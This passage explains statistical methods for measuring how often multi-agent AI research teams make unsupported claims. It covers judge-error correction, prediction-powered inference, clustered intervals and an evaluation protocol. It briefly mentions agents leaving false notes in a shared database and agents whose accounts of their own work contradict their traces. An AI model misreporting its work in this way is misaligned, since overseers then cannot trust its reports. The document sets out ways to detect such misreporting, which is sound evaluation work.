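Here *F* is the flagged rate, *T* the corrected rate, *D* the detection rate and *A* the false alarm rate. The judge checks *n* claims, and people label *u* unsupported claims and *s* supported claims to measure the judge's errors.

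With 1,000 verdicts, 50 labels of each kind and the judge from the first example, the 95% interval around an estimate of 30% runs from about 20% to 40%. Collecting a million verdicts would barely narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report an interval of 28% to 34%.

Asking the same judge again doesn't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten verdicts from one judge on the same item were equivalent to only about 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones, depending on the model.

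### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of human labels to correct an estimate based on many of the judge's verdicts, without estimating the judge's two error rates. For example, if a team has made 1,000 claims, people can label a random 100, and the method uses those labels to correct the error rate estimated from the judge's verdicts on all 1,000.

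1. The judge flags 31% of the 900 claims that people haven't labelled.
2. In the sample of 100, people find 28 unsupported claims and the judge flags 33. The judge therefore flags 5 points too many.
3. The estimate is 31% − 5%, or 26%.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in the sample)

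Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. If λ is 0.6, the estimate is 28% + 0.6 × (31% − 33%) = 26.8%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the classical correction in large samples. The table applies the paper's formulas to the judge with rates of 80% and 10%, assuming a true rate of 30% and 100 of 1,000 claims chosen at random for human labeling.

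| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.0 points |
| Classical correction | ±10.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.8 points |

In this example, the classical correction gives a less precise estimate than using the labels alone. It uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate directly how many claims are unsupported.

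Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = *m* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*)]

Here *m* is the number of human labels, *N* the total number of claims, and ρ the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.48, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 176 labels alone. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and found almost no benefit below 0.2.

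Arawjo also tested the method on 860 student essays about four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics. Six models scored the essays, and their average score agreed fairly well with human scores (κ = 0.66). A standard test on the models' raw scores found a significant difference between topics (p ≈ 0.0002). Prediction-powered inference with 30 human-scored essays per topic found no significant difference. Across 300 random selections of those essays, the corrected test wrongly found a difference 5% of the time, the expected rate at the usual significance threshold.

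In Fiedler's harder biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put the first model ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded that figure. On maths questions, where the judge was better and the models were almost level, the interval included the true difference. So PPI++ can give a misleading answer when the judge is very poor.

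The method also depends on a random sample. If people label only the claims that look suspicious, the standard calculation will be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions assume the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results, though some newer ones relax this assumption. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt using the labelled sample, because this would make the judge appear more accurate than it is.

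Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the classical correction remains unbiased when the labelled claims come from a team with a different true error rate, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both teams. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case. An evaluator with only old labels may therefore prefer the classical correction, but needs at least a few new labels to check that the judge's error rates have not changed.

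### Claims from one report are not independent

The margins above are correct only if every claim is a separate piece of evidence. But if the researcher misreads one table, ten sentences in the cycling report may be wrong for the same reason. Some questions are also harder than others, so error rates vary between reports. A thousand claims from 20 reports therefore give a less precise estimate of a team's error rate than a thousand claims from 1,000 reports.

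Suppose a team writes four reports with ten claims each, and the reports have 0, 1, 2 and 9 unsupported claims. The overall rate is 12/40, or 30%. Treating the claims as independent gives a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7 points.

To calculate it by task, compare each report with the three unsupported claims it would have at the average rate. The differences are −3, −2, −1 and 6. Square them, add them up, take the square root and divide by the number of claims:

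√(9 + 4 + 1 + 36) / 40 ≈ 0.18

The standard error is about 18 points, more than twice as large. This is essentially the clustered standard error that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. Miller found that it was three times the ordinary standard error on one reading test but only 10% larger on another.

For planning a study, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the factor by which grouping increases the variance, called the design effect:

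design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

The design effect is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of claims per task and *r* is the correlation between claims from the same task. If *r* is 0.1, 20 tasks with 50 claims each have a design effect of 5.9, so the 1,000 claims give about as much information as 169 independent ones. With 100 tasks and ten claims each, they give as much as about 526. For the same total number of claims, using more tasks therefore gives a more precise estimate than using more claims per task.

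When prompts are repeated, the effective sample size can be much smaller than the number of responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) collected 8,830 responses to 350 repeated prompts, but these gave only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, so its published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

Another way to get the interval is a bootstrap by task, which also works for corrected rates:

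1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims, verdicts and human labels from each drawn task together.
3. Recalculate the corrected rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) evaluated 2,000 decisions, five from each of 400 cases, and kept each case's decisions together when resampling. If the judge's error rates come from a separate labelled set, the evaluator has to resample that set too.

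Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when there are few tasks. Arawjo found this with most versions of the bootstrap for samples smaller than 100. If no task contains an error, every resample gives an error rate of 0% and the interval has zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by adding one invented person to the data, with one success and one failure. An evaluator could add an invented task in the same way.

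When two teams answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question first. If the teams' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, this halves the variance of the difference.

### Checks that need no judge

A judge's errors matter less when it makes fewer decisions. DeShong and colleagues recommend using a program for any check against a known answer, and a program can answer several questions about a cited report.

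Evaluators should check that each cited page exists before testing whether it supports the claim. Rao and colleagues point out that support scores overstate reliability if evaluators assume that every cited page exists. For example, if 10% of citations are fabricated and 80% of the others support their claims, only 72% of all citations do.

A program can also compare the citations with the retrieval log, provided the log is complete.

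Exact quotation matching takes a little more preparation. The researcher attaches a passage to each claim, and a program checks that the passage appears word for word in the stored page. The program should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, since lost spaces caused many of İlter's false alarms. A match proves that the words are on the page, but the judge still has to read them in context and decide whether they support the claim.

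Programs can also check calculations. If the orchestrator cites the trip counts for 2023 and 2024, a program can work out the percentage change.

Computers can check much more in mathematics. Martin describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem, along with the definitions those statements used. A grader checked each submitted proof. An agent could leave a false note in the shared database, but the note couldn't make an invalid step pass the check.

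No judge had to decide whether the proof was right, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Most research reports can't be checked this way, because nobody can write a formal definition of "cycling is growing" that settles which counters the city should have used.

### A protocol for measuring one team

This protocol is for an evaluator who has access to the team's traces. The sample sizes are suggestions based on the calculations above.

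1. Choose at least 100 tasks that resemble the team's real work. Run the team on each and store the full trace, including the text of every page.
2. Split the reports into claims using a fixed rule, and draw ten claims that need a citation from each report at random. This gives long and short reports equal weight.
3. Check links, retrieval logs, quotations and calculations with programs. Record "could not check" separately from "failed".
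4. Have a judge decide whether the cited sources support each of the 1,000 claims. Settle its model, prompt and threshold beforehand, using other claims.
5. Have people label two random claims from each report without seeing the judge's verdict. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per system, but 30 would leave a margin of about 12 points in the example above. The 200 labels here would reduce it to about 5, before any allowance for grouping by task.
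6. Estimate the unsupported rate with PPI++ and calculate its interval by task.
7. Check whether the 200 claims are true, using sources the team didn't supply. Separately, compare what the agents said about their own work with the trace.
8. Trace a sample of the confirmed errors back to the agents that introduced them.

At the ten minutes per sentence that Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed, one person would take about 33 hours to label support for 200 claims. Checking whether they are true would take longer. The evaluator should then report these quantities:

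| Subject | Quantities to report |
|---|---|
| Sample | Number of tasks, claims and human labels, how the evaluator chose them, and how often two people agreed |
| Existence | Share of citations that are fabricated, share that no agent retrieved, and share that nobody could check |
| Support | Raw flagged rate, corrected unsupported rate with its 95% interval by task, citation recall and citation precision |
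| Judge | Model version, prompt, detection rate, false alarm rate, ρ², and how much of each source it read |
| Accuracy | Share of the human-checked claims that are true, with an interval by task |
| Honesty | Share of the agents' statements about their own work that the trace contradicts, and share of failed steps they didn't mention |
| Origin | Each agent's share of the confirmed errors, and the rule for assigning blame |
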